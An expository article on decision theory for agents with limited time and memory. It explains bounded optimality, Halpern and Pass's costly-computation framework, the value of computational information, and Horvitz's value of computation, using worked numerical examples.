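# Choosing an algorithm under limits on time and memory: the decision theory of resource-bounded agents

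## Why the object of choice is an algorithm and not an action

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm, animal or machine, should choose when it cares about what happens and is unsure what each choice will lead to. In the standard theory, the agent chooses an action, and finding the best one takes no time or memory, but real agents need both. Since the 1950s, economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to account for this in the theory. In the most precise attempts, the agent or its designer chooses an algorithm, a complete rule for turning inputs into actions, and then accepts whatever actions the algorithm produces.

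### What expected utility leaves out

The standard theory comes down to one formula. Let *s* range over the states of the world (the ways things might be), let Pr(*s*) be the probability the agent gives to each, and let *u*(*s*, *a*) be the utility of action *a* in state *s*, a number that measures how good the result is. The expected utility of *a* is then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s)\, u(s,a)$$

and a rational agent takes an action for which this sum is highest. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry has a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. To someone who cares only about money it is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. Raise the chance of losing to two thirds and it is worth nothing.

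Calculating the expected utilities of two actions over two states takes four multiplications, but the work grows quickly with the size of the problem. Twenty successive choices with ten options each give 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that evaluated a billion plans a second would need about 3,200 years to evaluate them all. Memory requirements also grow quickly. If fifty yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are about 10¹⁵ states, and a plain table of their probabilities takes up about nine petabytes. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) point out in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* that the probabilities or the utilities can be hard to compute, and that finding the best action can be hard even when both are easy.

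The formula has no term for any of this. L. J. Savage, one of the theory's founders, noted that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. This is because the digit follows logically from what the person already knows about π, and coherent probabilities have to respect logic. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox.

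Adding thinking to the list of actions does not fix the problem, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*. Suppose Left has an expected utility of 10 and Right has 6. A third option, Calculate, lowers utility by 1 and leads the agent to take whichever of the two the calculation favors. If the agent thinks the calculation is equally likely to favor Left or Right, and its result gives no information about the outside world, Calculate has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 − 1 = 7, which is less than that of Left. Whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the results, the expected utility of Calculate is a weighted average of those of Left and Right, minus the penalty for calculating. It can therefore never exceed the higher of the two, so the theory seems to forbid calculation altogether.

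Schwarz argues that calculation is a waste for a perfectly coherent agent that knows its own probabilities and utilities, because such an agent already knows the answer. He also considers a different reply, which compares Calculate only with other ways of reaching a decision, such as trusting one's instincts. On that comparison, calculation is sometimes worthwhile. He has doubts about this reply, because a person at a fork in the road can apparently just go left, and because choosing a way of deciding seems to require first choosing how to make that choice. These doubts are a serious problem for an agent that must pick its own method in the middle of a decision, but much less of one for an engineer who picks a method for a machine beforehand. The engineer's position is the natural one for this theory. Icard (2023) takes it explicitly in *Resource Rationality*, where the theorist assesses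 the agent's program from outside, without assuming that the agent does so itself.

### Programs, running time and memory

To compare algorithms, we need to define exactly what an algorithm is and what resources it uses. The usual model is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. A fixed table of rules determines, from the current state and the symbol under the head, what to write in the cell, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The input is on the tape at the start, and the output is on the tape when the machine halts. Some versions can also flip a coin at each step. Computer scientists generally assume that a Turing machine can compute any function that a mechanical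 procedure can.

Running time is the number of steps before the machine halts, and memory use is the number of cells it needs. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left; if it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and halts. It needs one step on 0110 but four on 0111, because it has to carry. Resource use therefore depends on both the program and the input, so the theory uses a complexity function, which takes a program *M* and an input (called the agent's "type") and returns a number. The number may count steps or cells, or it may measure something about the program itself, such as how many internal states it has or, as Halpern and colleagues suggest, how hard it is to think of.

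A finite automaton is a simpler machine. It has no tape to write on, only a fixed number of internal states, and it moves between them as inputs arrive. All it remembers about the past is which state it is in, so these are its memory states. Here is one with three, for an investor who receives a good or a bad signal about a company each day:

| Memory state | After a good signal | After a bad signal | Action |
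|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to 2 | stay in 1 | sell |
| 2 | go to 3 | go to 1 | hold |
| 3 | stay in 3 | go to 2 | buy |

If the automaton starts in state 2 and receives four good signals and then two bad ones, it passes through states 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, and sells. If it receives the same six signals with the two bad ones first, it passes through 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and buys. An investor who kept a running tally of good minus bad signals would treat the two sequences alike. But over a hundred days that tally can take 201 values, so keeping it requires 201 memory states, and with no limit on the number of days, no finite automaton can keep it.

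### Four standards of rationality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian set out four possible answers to the question of what a designer should require of a program that will run on a real machine. They applied them to a personal computer that plays chess against grandmasters under tournament rules, where a player whose clock runs out loses.

Under the classical standard of perfect rationality, an agent always does whatever maximises its expected utility, given what it has observed so far. For the chess computer, this defines a function from everything it has seen to the action with the most expected points. The definition fails because it doesn't take the computer into account. Russell and Subramanian call a function feasible for a machine if some program on that machine delivers each output when it is due. Computability is a weaker condition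 because it only requires each output to arrive eventually. Perfect chess is computable, but they claim that no program on the computer can play it within the time limit.

A calculatively rational agent eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to think. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game meets this standard, but Russell and Subramanian, as an illustration, put its delay at a factor of 10⁵⁰. If the rules allow three minutes for a move, the program finds the right move after roughly 6 × 10⁴⁴ years, long after it has lost the game on time. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) makes the same criticism, that the standard requires the optimal action to be computable but puts no condition on the complexity of computing it. Much of early artificial intelligence nevertheless started from programs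 of this kind and then tried to speed them up. Russell and Subramanian suspect that such programs are poor starting points, though they admit they have no proof.

A metalevel rational agent accounts for the time that computation takes. For each decision, it finds the best combination of a sequence of computations and the action they select. A chess program computes by expanding positions, which means looking at the moves available from a position and passing the evaluations back up the tree. A metalevel rational program would expand exactly those positions that lead it to the best move it can find before time runs out. But working out which positions to expand also takes time. If a program could expand any of thirty positions at each of ten steps, it would have about 590 trillion sequences to choose among, and choosing well among them is often harder than choosing a move. Approximations of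 metalevel rationality do work. Programmers limit how far a chess program looks ahead by using metareasoning, which is computation that decides which further computation to do and when to stop. Metareasoning combines well with anytime algorithms, which have an answer ready at any moment and tend to improve it the longer they run. However, these methods don't guarantee that the approximation is good.

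The metalevel standard goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. He discussed rational behaviour in *Rational Decisions*, a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the early observation that rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to follow. In 1971 he gave the name "type II rationality" to "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". At least on Russell and Subramanian's reading, he optimised the deliberation behind one decision at a time. His own procedure for controlling a chess program was simple and nearly practical, but far from optimal. A type II agent has trouble justifying such a procedure, because a better course of computation nearly always exists for the single move at hand.

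Herbert Simon, the economist who coined the term "bounded rationality", gave up optimising. In the 1950s he proposed satisficing instead, which means examining options until one reaches a preset aspiration level and then stopping. A house-hunter who scores houses out of ten, will accept a seven, and views houses scoring 3, 5, 8 and 9 in that order buys the third and never sees the fourth. For some problems one can calculate the best aspiration level, but Russell and Subramanian object that this tunes only one number in a design Simon had already fixed, and that a quite different design might do better.

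Their own standard, bounded optimality, removes the restriction. It takes as fixed the architecture *H*, meaning the hardware together with the interpreter that runs programs on it. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that *H* can run does better in expectation in the environments the agent will face. If the chess computer has eight megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ bits, there are 2 to the power 2²⁶ possible programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Because that number is finite, at least one program must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, although no one knows which. Any such program is bounded-optimal by definition, whereas a perfectly rational program may not exist on the same machine.

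The existence of a bounded optimal program is only a modest point in favor of bounded optimality as a standard. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey, cites the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein for the view that bounded optimality is hard to achieve in practice. The survey also reports that Russell's later textbook with Peter Norvig replaces metalevel rationality in the 1995 list with Simon's bounded rationality, so the four standards vary between sources. The argument for bounded optimality does not depend on which list is used. Programs generate both the actions and the computations, and a program is the only one of the three that a designer controls.

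### Two ways to make computation scarce

Game theorists also came to treat the algorithm as the object of choice in the 1980s, while studying repeated games. Halpern and colleagues trace two approaches to this work. In the charging approach, which Ariel Rubinstein used in 1986, players could choose any finite automaton but were penalized for its memory states. In the limiting approach, Abraham Neyman had in 1985 capped the number of memory states without penalizing their use. Both approaches extend to other resources and to agents who are not playing against anyone. Icard calls them "cost-theoretic" and "panoramic". In the first, Icard defines a program's value as its performance minus a penalty for running it. The second has no penalty and represents resource limits only by restricting which programs are available.

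Suppose program A scores 60 points and takes 1 second, B scores 80 and takes 5 seconds, and C scores 90 and takes 20 seconds. If the agent loses one point for each second it uses, the net scores are 59, 75 and 70, so it should run B. If it instead has a limit of four seconds and no deduction for time, it can only run A. If the limit is twenty seconds, it should run C, because it gains nothing by finishing early.

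With either approach, the timing of the choice matters. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that receives a whole number and has to answer whether it is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and the agent may pass for a safe $1. If the program were chosen after the number was fixed, the best one would just print "prime" for a prime or "not prime" for any other number, then halt. It would do no testing and need almost no computation, but the agent does not know which of these two programs it needs. One can model this uncertainty by having the agent choose its program before it learns the number, so that the program has to do well across all the numbers that might turn up, each weighted by its probability.

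A program that wins this comparison may still give the wrong answer on the number it receives. Russell and Subramanian note that some utilitarians made a similar move when they began to judge general rules for acting instead of single acts. The utilitarians' reason, however, was not the difficulty of computing the right act.

The best program can depend on how likely each input is, even though the correct answer for each input stays the same. If every number below 2⁴⁰ is equally likely, only about one in 27 is prime, and a program that prints "not prime" without reading its input earns about $925 on average. A perfect test would add only about $75, before subtracting the cost of running it. If half the inputs are prime, the same program earns nothing on average, passing every time earns $1, and a perfect test earns $1,000 minus its running cost.

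## Charging the agent for computation

To charge an agent for computation, a theory has to specify what the agent may choose, what it is unsure of, and how computation affects its utility. Halpern and Pass did this for games with several players in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2010) and applied the resulting model to the security of cryptographic protocols. Their *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) adapts the model to a single agent.

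### The parts of a computational decision problem

A computational decision problem has eight parts. The right-hand column of the table applies them to a version of the primality problem in which a right answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1.

| Part | Meaning | In the primality problem |
|---|---|---|
| States, *S* | the ways things might be | whether the number is prime, and how each program performs on it |
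| Types, *T* | the inputs a program may receive | the whole numbers below 2⁴⁰ |
| Actions, *A* | what a program may do | print 0 ("not prime"), 1 ("prime") or 2 ("pass") |
| Probabilities, Pr | how likely each pair of state and type is | for example, every number equally likely |
| Available machines, 𝓜 | the Turing machines the agent may choose from | various tests, and programs that always print the same answer |
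| Complexity function, 𝒞 | the cost of running a machine on a type in a state | 0 if the machine finishes within 2²⁰ steps, otherwise 10 |
| Output function, 𝒪 | the action a machine produces on a type in a state | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Utility, *u* | the value of an action, given the state, the type and the complexity | 10 for a right answer or 1 for passing, minus the complexity |

The state covers everything relevant apart from the type, and the two can be correlated. If a medical program takes a patient's symptoms as input, the symptoms are its type and the disease is part of the state. The output function 𝒪(*M*, *s*, *t*) gives the output of machine *M* on type *t* in state *s*. It includes the state because the agent may not know what the program will print, even though the program and its input determine the output.

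The expected utility of a machine is then

$$EU(M)=\sum_{s\in S,\;t\in T}\Pr(s,t)\;u\big(s,\,t,\,\mathcal{O}(M,s,t),\,\mathcal{C}(M,s,t)\big)$$

For each pair of state and type, the utility depends on what the machine does and the computational resources it uses. The machine's expected utility is the sum of these utilities, each weighted by the probability of its pair. The agent chooses the machine with the highest expected utility.

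Halpern and Pass give no payoff for a wrong answer in this version of the problem, so suppose it is −10. A program that answers nine inputs in ten correctly but overruns the limit on one input in five gains an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 from its answers and loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 from its overruns, so its expected utility is 6. A cruder program that never overruns and is right eight times in ten also has an expected utility of 6. The agent should be indifferent between the two programs and prefer either one to passing.

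The complexity function can take forms other than a step at a deadline, and utility can depend on it in ways other than subtraction. Rubinstein's penalty for memory states is a special case with no types. This generality makes the framework hard to refute. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, point out that for any strategy a machine can compute, some assignment of penalties makes it the best one, because the theorist can penalize every alternative heavily enough. They reply that people do stay with strategies they know to be inferior because switching takes effort. Still, the framework predicts nothing about behavior until someone chooses a particular complexity function. For example, a penalty for each piece of evidence the agent reads is enough to produce some well-known human biases.

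### Impossible states

The number 1,022,117 is 1,009 × 1,013, so it is not prime. Suppose an agent that has not worked this out must say whether the number is prime. It has a program *M* that it trusts to answer correctly, but it gives only a two-thirds probability to *M* finishing within the limit. It also thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not, whether or not *M* finishes in time. Its situation has four states:

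| State | Probability | Prime? | *M* in time? | Run *M* | Print "prime" | Print "not prime" | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | yes | yes | 10 | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | yes | no | 0 | 10 | −10 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | no | yes | 10 | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/6 | no | no | 0 | −10 | 10 | 1 |
| Expected utility | | | | 6.67 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Running *M* is the best choice, and it would remain so until the agent's probability that *M* finishes in time fell below one tenth.

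States 1 and 2 contradict arithmetic. One of the other two does as well, because the number of steps *M* takes on 1,022,117 is also a mathematical fact. At least three of the four states are therefore impossible, but the agent needs all four. If the theorist deleted the impossible ones, the agent would be certain that the number is not prime. It would print "not prime" without computing anything and would have no reason to run any program. Halpern and colleagues allow for impossible states with a function Prime(*s*, *t*), which equals 1 if *t* is prime in state *s* and 0 otherwise, even when this contradicts arithmetic.

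Impossible states also explain why calculation can help here but could not in Schwarz's example, where its result gave no information about the world. Here the number is prime in some states and not in others, and the output of *M* varies accordingly, so the program can do better than any fixed answer.

Philosophers had the idea first. On the usual account of knowledge, an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, describe the trouble with this account. Logical truths hold in every possible world, so the agent knows all of them, together with every logical consequence of anything else it knows. An attacker trying to break a code by factoring a large number would know the factors from the start. Halpern and Pucella compare four remedies:

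- list outright the sentences that the agent knows;
- require the agent to be aware of a sentence before it can know it;
- count a sentence as known if the agent's own algorithm returns "Yes" when asked about it;
- let the agent consider worlds in which the laws of logic fail.

All four remedies can represent any state of knowledge, but only if the theory allows agents that consider no world possible. If an agent must consider at least one world possible, the four are no longer equivalent. Halpern and Pucella note that this matters especially once probability is introduced. Probabilities must add up to one, so the agent needs at least one possible world to assign them to. This makes the fourth remedy a natural fit for decision theory.

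Nothing in the definition of an impossible world limits how absurd it may be, so an agent could give even odds to 4 being prime. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, observes that if anything can be true in an impossible world, it is easy to model agents that cannot make the simplest deduction, but much harder to model an agent that reasons moderately well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes Mark Jago's proposal to admit only impossibilities that are not obvious. A person may then consider a world where Fermat's Last Theorem is false, but not one where 0 equals 1. Jago's approach relies partly on proofs, and the entry raises the worry that a proof's length may be a poor guide to how obvious its conclusion is.

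This gap matters in practice for the charging approach, because the choice of program depends on the probabilities of the impossible states, which the theory doesn't supply. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, discusses the same gap as "logical uncertainty". It calls for a theory that combines logic with probability, and points out that any beliefs about logic that a machine can compute must leave something out, because there are always more consequences to draw. Halpern and Pass assume that the agent can assign a probability to an event such as "this machine will halt within 10,000 steps", though they acknowledge that working out such probabilities also takes computation.

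### Choosing before or after the input

In the $1,000 version of the problem, the agent had to choose its program before seeing the number, because otherwise the best program would just print the answer. *Algorithmic Rationality* gives an example of how much this timing can matter. The input is a random odd number between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. A right answer scores 2, a wrong answer scores −1,000, and passing scores 1. Any program that does more than print a fixed answer loses 2 for running time.

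Suppose the agent must choose a program before it sees the number. A perfect primality test earns 2 for the right answer but loses 2 for its computation, leaving 0. A program that always prints "not prime" is right about 97 percent of the time, but its errors on the other 3 percent bring its average down to about −27. The best program declines to answer every time and earns 1. Yet for each number, a program that just prints the right answer and stops would earn 2.

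This gap cannot arise in standard decision theory. If a rule does badly on one input, the agent can change its action on that input and leave the rest alone, so the best rule overall is also the best for each input. Once computation lowers the agent's utility, the computation needed for such a change counts against it. A program that gives the right answer for every number has to test each one or store a vast list of answers, and either lowers the agent's utility.

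An agent that chooses after seeing its input still faces a real problem if it doesn't know the answer. The agent asked whether 1,022,117 is prime could have printed "not prime" at once, but it had no reason to trust that answer. A theorist can represent this ignorance either by making the agent choose before it sees the input or by giving it impossible states. Halpern and Pass think the right timing depends on the application. A company that writes a chess program has to choose before it knows the positions, whereas someone who has just heard a sum can decide whether to use a calculator. The model doesn't charge the agent in either case for working out which program is best.

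### What a good algorithm is worth

In the earlier example of numbers below 2⁴⁰, a right answer scores 10, passing scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −10. Suppose that every available program finishes within 2²⁰ steps and so incurs no charge. An answer that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10. The agent should guess when this exceeds the 1 it would get for passing, which happens when *p* is above 0.55, and otherwise pass.

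If every number is equally likely, a program that always prints "not prime" earns 20 × 0.9625 − 10 = 9.25. Learning a perfect algorithm is therefore worth only 0.75, the same proportion as in the $1,000 version. Halpern and Pass mention a program that would do slightly better, which runs a naive test until the limit and prints "not prime" unless the test shows otherwise. An agent that already had this program would gain even less from a perfect algorithm.

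If half the inputs are prime, an agent that knows no useful test again does best by passing, which earns 1. A perfect algorithm is then worth 9, twelve times as much as before.

Halpern and Pass put the value in this second case at close to 9, reasoning that the agent's best existing program is unlikely to earn much more than 1. That seems too pessimistic. If the non-primes are a random selection of those below 2⁴⁰, about 52 percent of them are even. A program can read the last binary digit and print "not prime" for a 0 and "prime" for a 1. It is right about 76 percent of the time and earns about 5.2, so a perfect algorithm would add only 4.8. The figure of 9 fits a case where the agent's quick checks can't detect any of the non-primes, for example because each is the product of two large primes.

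An agent may also want to know whether a program is good before running it. Suppose again that half the inputs are prime and the agent knows no test. It gives probability *q* to a fast program *M* being always right, and thinks that otherwise *M* does no better than a coin toss. Without more information, it can run *M* for an expected payoff of 10*q* or pass for a payoff of 1. If it first learns whether *M* is good, it can run *M* if it is good and pass if it is bad, for an expected payoff of 10*q* + (1 − *q*). This information is worth 0.18 when *q* is 0.02, 0.9 when *q* is 0.1, and 0.1 when *q* is 0.9. Its value is low at both ends because it would probably not change what the agent does.

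### The value of computational information

Decision theorists already had a measure of the value of information. Halpern and Pass illustrate it with an investor who can buy either a bond worth 1 for certain or a stock worth 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 with probability 1/3. The stock has an expected utility of only 2/3, so the investor buys the bond. An investor who knew in advance how the stock would do would buy it if it were going to be worth 3 and buy the bond otherwise, for an expected utility of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3. The value of the information is therefore 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

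The value of computational information is the same difference, with programs in place of actions. Let *Q* divide the states into cells, and suppose the agent learns which cell *q* contains the true state. The value of learning it is

$$\sum_{q\in Q}\Pr(q)\,\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}EU(M\mid q)\;-\;\sup_{M\in\mathcal{M}}EU(M)$$

Here *EU*(*M* | *q*) is the expected utility of *M* given that the state is in *q*. "Sup" stands for supremum, the highest value that the programs reach or approach. The definition needs it because an infinite set of programs may have no best member, as when each program in an endless series does slightly better than the one before.

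Halpern and Pass apply the definition to an agent deciding how much to pay for the first 20 digits of a safe's combination. The combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The safe contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and learning the number is worth $1,000,000.

On the standard measure, learning 20 of the combination's 40 binary digits is worth nothing, because the digits have no bearing on which number is in the safe. The probability of each number stays at one in a thousand. But the digits make the search much easier. Before learning them, the agent can try 2²⁰ of the 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, so its chance of success is one in 1,048,576 and the attempt is worth about $0.95. Afterwards only 2²⁰ combinations remain, and the agent can try them all. The attempt is then worth the full $1,000,000, so the digits are worth about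 $999,999.05.

Each digit doubles the chance of success, so later digits are worth much more than earlier ones. The first is worth about 95 cents. The twentieth is worth $500,000 because it raises the chance from one half to certainty, so with this deadline a twenty-first would be worth nothing.

The formula lets the agent choose a program after it learns *q*, so the agent can pick one with the 20 digits built in. Halpern and Pass also consider a stricter version, in which the agent commits beforehand to a single program that must read the digits and use them. If reading a digit took as long as one attempt, the program would have to leave 20 combinations untried, and the information would lose about $19 of its value. They prefer the first version for most purposes because an agent that has just received information may be willing to think hard about it. The stricter version suits an agent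 that cannot change its program once the information arrives.

A faster computer can have value for the same reason. Halpern and Pass define the value of a speed-up as the difference between what the best program earns with the new complexity function and what the best program earned with the old one. The three programs in the earlier example score 60, 80 and 90 points in 1, 5 and 20 seconds, and each second loses the agent a point, so it runs the second program for a net 75. On a machine twice as fast, the net scores are 59.5, 77.5 and 80, so the agent switches to the third program and the speed-up is worth 5 points. Had it kept its old program, it would have gained only 2.5. For the safe, doubling the speed is worth about 95 cents, the same as one digit, and a machine would have to be about a million times faster for the speed-up to be worth as much as the first 20 digits.

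### Conversation and zero knowledge

A conversation can be worth more than a fixed message because the agent can base each question on the answers so far. Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 100 at random and the agent receives 100 for guessing it. An unaided guess earns 1 on average. Each yes-or-no question can double the chance of success, so six questions raise the expected payoff to 64. Seven questions can distinguish 128 cases, which is enough to identify the number. The agent asks whether the number is above 50, then whether it is above 75 or above 25, depending on the first answer, and keeps halving the range until one number is left. The conversation raises the expected payoff from 1 to 100, so it is worth 99.

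If computation is free, the value of a conversation reduces to the value of information, which is what the transcript from the best way of asking questions would be worth. Halpern and Pass show that this no longer holds when computation has a cost. In their example, a less helpful informant multiplies two large primes, sends the agent the product, and reveals the secret number only if the agent sends back the factors. The best transcript includes the secret, so it is worth 99, but to produce it the agent must factor the product, and most experts believe that factoring large numbers is hard. If factoring would cost the agent 30, the conversation is worth 69. If it would cost more than 99, the agent does better to ignore the informant, and the conversation is worth nothing.

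Halpern and Pass therefore define the computational value of a conversation as

$$\sup_{M}EU(M\text{ with }I)\;-\;\sup_{M}EU(M\text{ with a silent partner})$$

where *I* is the informant, itself a Turing machine that may know things about the world that the agent does not. The agent chooses one program in advance to ask the questions, interpret the replies and act on them, and it pays for all three. It cannot switch to a better program after hearing a particular reply.

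The definition gives a decision-theoretic account of zero-knowledge proofs. In these cryptographic proofs, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a prover might show that a number is the product of two primes while keeping the primes secret.

In a simple illustration, a color-blind verifier holds two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, and asks the prover whether he swapped them. A prover who saw no difference would guess right twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The verifier soon becomes convinced that the colors differ, but he does not learn which ball is red. He could have written the transcript himself, because he knew each time whether he had swapped the balls.

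Cryptographers use this observation to define zero-knowledge proofs. A proof is zero-knowledge if, however the verifier behaves, a program called a simulator can reproduce the verifier's side of the exchange without the prover's help. The simulator may take somewhat longer than the conversation did. The proof has precision *p* if, whenever the verifier spends time *t* on the conversation, the simulator can reproduce it in time at most *p*(*n*, *t*), where *n* is the length of the statement being proved.

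Halpern and Pass proved that talking to the prover in a zero-knowledge proof with precision *p* is worth no more to an agent than a speed-up by a factor of *p*. Roughly, this is because the agent could gain as much alone by running the simulator and acting on the result. That takes longer, but a computer faster by a factor of *p* makes up for the delay. If the simulator takes at most twice as long as the conversation, and doubling the computer's speed would be worth 5 points to the agent, the conversation is worth at most 5 points.

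The theorem has three conditions. The agent must already know that the statement is true, so the bound covers only what the conversation adds to that knowledge. The agent must also know every program's output and resource use, and must never prefer a more resource-intensive computation for its own sake. The second condition excludes the uncertainty that impossible states represent. An agent unsure whether its programs work might therefore gain more from the prover than the theorem allows.

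### How this differs from the value of computation

Eric Horvitz had put a value on computation more than twenty years earlier, and Halpern and Pass describe their notion as related to his but not quite the same. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz separated the value of an answer from the losses incurred in obtaining it, such as the harm done by delay. An answer usually improves as the program runs, but its value minus these losses rises to a peak and then falls, so the program should stop at the peak. Urgency can also change which method is best. In Horvitz's example, a method that improves slowly but eventually gives a better answer suits a patient who can wait, while a method that makes faster progress at the start is better for a patient whose oxygen is running low.

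Horvitz (2001), in *Principles and applications of continual computation*, gives the formula. If the program has a partial result π and continues with method *S* for time *t*, the expected value of computation is

$$EVC(t)=\sum_{j}p(\pi'_j\mid\pi,S,t)\,u_o(\pi'_j)\;-\;u_o(\pi)\;-\;\text{Cost}(t)$$

The π′ⱼ are the results it might reach, and *u*ₒ is the value of a result before subtracting the cost of finding it.

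A medical case from Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman's *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989) shows how the calculation works. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, she needs a ventilator at once, but if they are not, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. A program is calculating the probability of failure from a large network of medical facts. Say that the outcomes have these utilities:

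| | Lungs failing | Lungs not failing |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 70 | 80 |
| No ventilator | 10 | 100 |

With these numbers, she should have the ventilator if the probability of failure is above 0.25. The program's current estimate is 0.2, so withholding the ventilator is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 82. The program assigns probability 1/3 to a complete calculation giving 0.5 and 2/3 to it giving 0.05. At 0.5 the better choice is the ventilator, worth 75, and at 0.05 it is withholding the ventilator, worth 95.5. The average is about 88.7, so finishing the calculation would add 6.7 if it took no time. If it takes three minutes and each minute of delay reduces the value by 1, the net gain is 3.7 and the program should continue. If each minute reduces the value by 3, the net is −2.3 and the program should stop and recommend withholding the ventilator.

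The program in this example is uncertain about the final probability even though its own data, the network, already determine it, much like the agent that does not know whether 1,022,117 is prime. Horvitz's measure is the net gain from running a computation for longer, and it can be negative. The value of computational information is the gain from learning a fact before choosing a program, without subtracting what the agent gives up to learn it. In the version where the agent chooses afterwards, this value cannot be negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. In the safe example, the next thousand attempts are worth about a tenth of a cent before subtracting their cost, while learning the first 20 digits is worth almost a million dollars.

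Halpern and Pass suggest that their framework could provide a formal basis for Horvitz's work. One way is to treat "think for *t* minutes, then act" as a separate program for each *t*. *EVC*(*t*) is then the expected utility of that program minus that of the program that acts immediately. But a theorist can compare these programs without time pressure, while Horvitz's system may have to calculate the value of computation as the patient waits. Horvitz and colleagues warn that this overhead can be significant and suggest doing some of the analysis in advance.

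## Choosing the best program for a given machine and deadline

If a designer does all the analysis in advance, the agent does not have to reason about its own reasoning. Russell and Subramanian study the designer's problem under the limiting approach. They give methods for finding a bounded-optimal program within a simple class and prove that the methods work.

### The feasible set

At each time step, an agent receives a percept (whatever its sensors register) and produces an action. An agent function *f* gives an action for every possible history of percepts. It describes behaviour without reference to any machine.

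In each time step, the architecture *H* takes a program *M*, the program's internal state and the latest percept, executes a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. If the program has not reached a decision, the action may be to do nothing. Running *M* on *H* therefore produces an agent function, Agent(*M*, *H*). If 𝓛 is the set of programs that *H* can run, the feasible set is

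$$\text{Feasible}(H)=\{\,f : f=\text{Agent}(M,H)\ \text{for some } M\in\mathcal{L}\,\}$$

Some computable functions are not in this set because *H* cannot compute their answers by the time they are due. Suppose *H* executes 1,000 instructions per time step, and the fastest available test for whether a certain number is prime takes 5,000. A function that gives the right answer in the same step as the number arrives is not feasible, but one that does nothing for four steps and gives the right answer in the fifth is feasible. If the answer is due in the third step, the best *H* can do is make a good guess.

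A function can also need more memory than the machine has. Suppose an agent receives one of two percepts at each of four time steps and responds each time with one of two actions. It can face 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 different histories, so there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible agent functions, all of them computable. A machine with room for only a ten-bit program can run at most 1,024 different programs, so it can produce at most 1,024 of these functions.

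To compare programs, the designer assigns a probability *p*(*E*) to each environment *E* the agent might face and a utility *U* to each possible history of the world. The program itself need not represent either. Writing effects(*f*, *E*) for the history that *f* brings about in *E*, the value of a program is

$$V(M,H)=\sum_{E}p(E)\,U\big(\text{effects}(\text{Agent}(M,H),E)\big)$$

and a bounded-optimal program is one that attains the maximum:

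$$M^{*}=\underset{M\in\mathcal{L}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;V(M,H)$$

A perfectly rational agent maximises the same sum, but over all agent functions rather than only the feasible ones.

### Decision procedures

Finding *M*\* is hard when 𝓛 contains every program that fits on a real computer, so Russell and Subramanian restrict both the environment and the programs. Their environments consist of separate episodes, each of which ends when the agent acts and starts in a state drawn at random from the same distribution. Their example is a mail-sorting machine. A camera scans a letter, a program reads the zip code, and the machine sends the letter to a bin. Where one letter goes doesn't affect which letter comes next, so a program that does better on a single letter also does better overall.

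Each program is a fixed sequence of decision procedures. A decision procedure is a black box that takes the input and recommends an action. Each procedure has a run time *t* and a quality *q*, which is the expected utility of its recommendation if the agent acts on it at the start of the episode. The architecture runs the procedures one after another on the same input. When time runs out or the sequence ends, it takes the action that the best finished procedure recommended.

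This class of programs is narrow. No procedure can build on another's results, and the program cannot use an early answer to decide what to run next. The proofs show that a sequence is the best one possible with the available procedures, but a machine that could run more flexible programs might do better. Russell and Subramanian's results allow much more variation than tuning Simon's aspiration level, though both apply only within a design chosen beforehand.

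### Known deadlines and fixed costs

For example, a quick procedure might run for 1 second and have quality 0.4, while a slow one runs for 6 seconds and has quality 0.8.

When the deadline is known, acting early brings no benefit and acting late achieves nothing, so the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With 5 seconds available, the agent should run the quick procedure, and with 6 or more, the slow one. Running the quick one first would never help, because the agent would discard its answer once the slow one finished.

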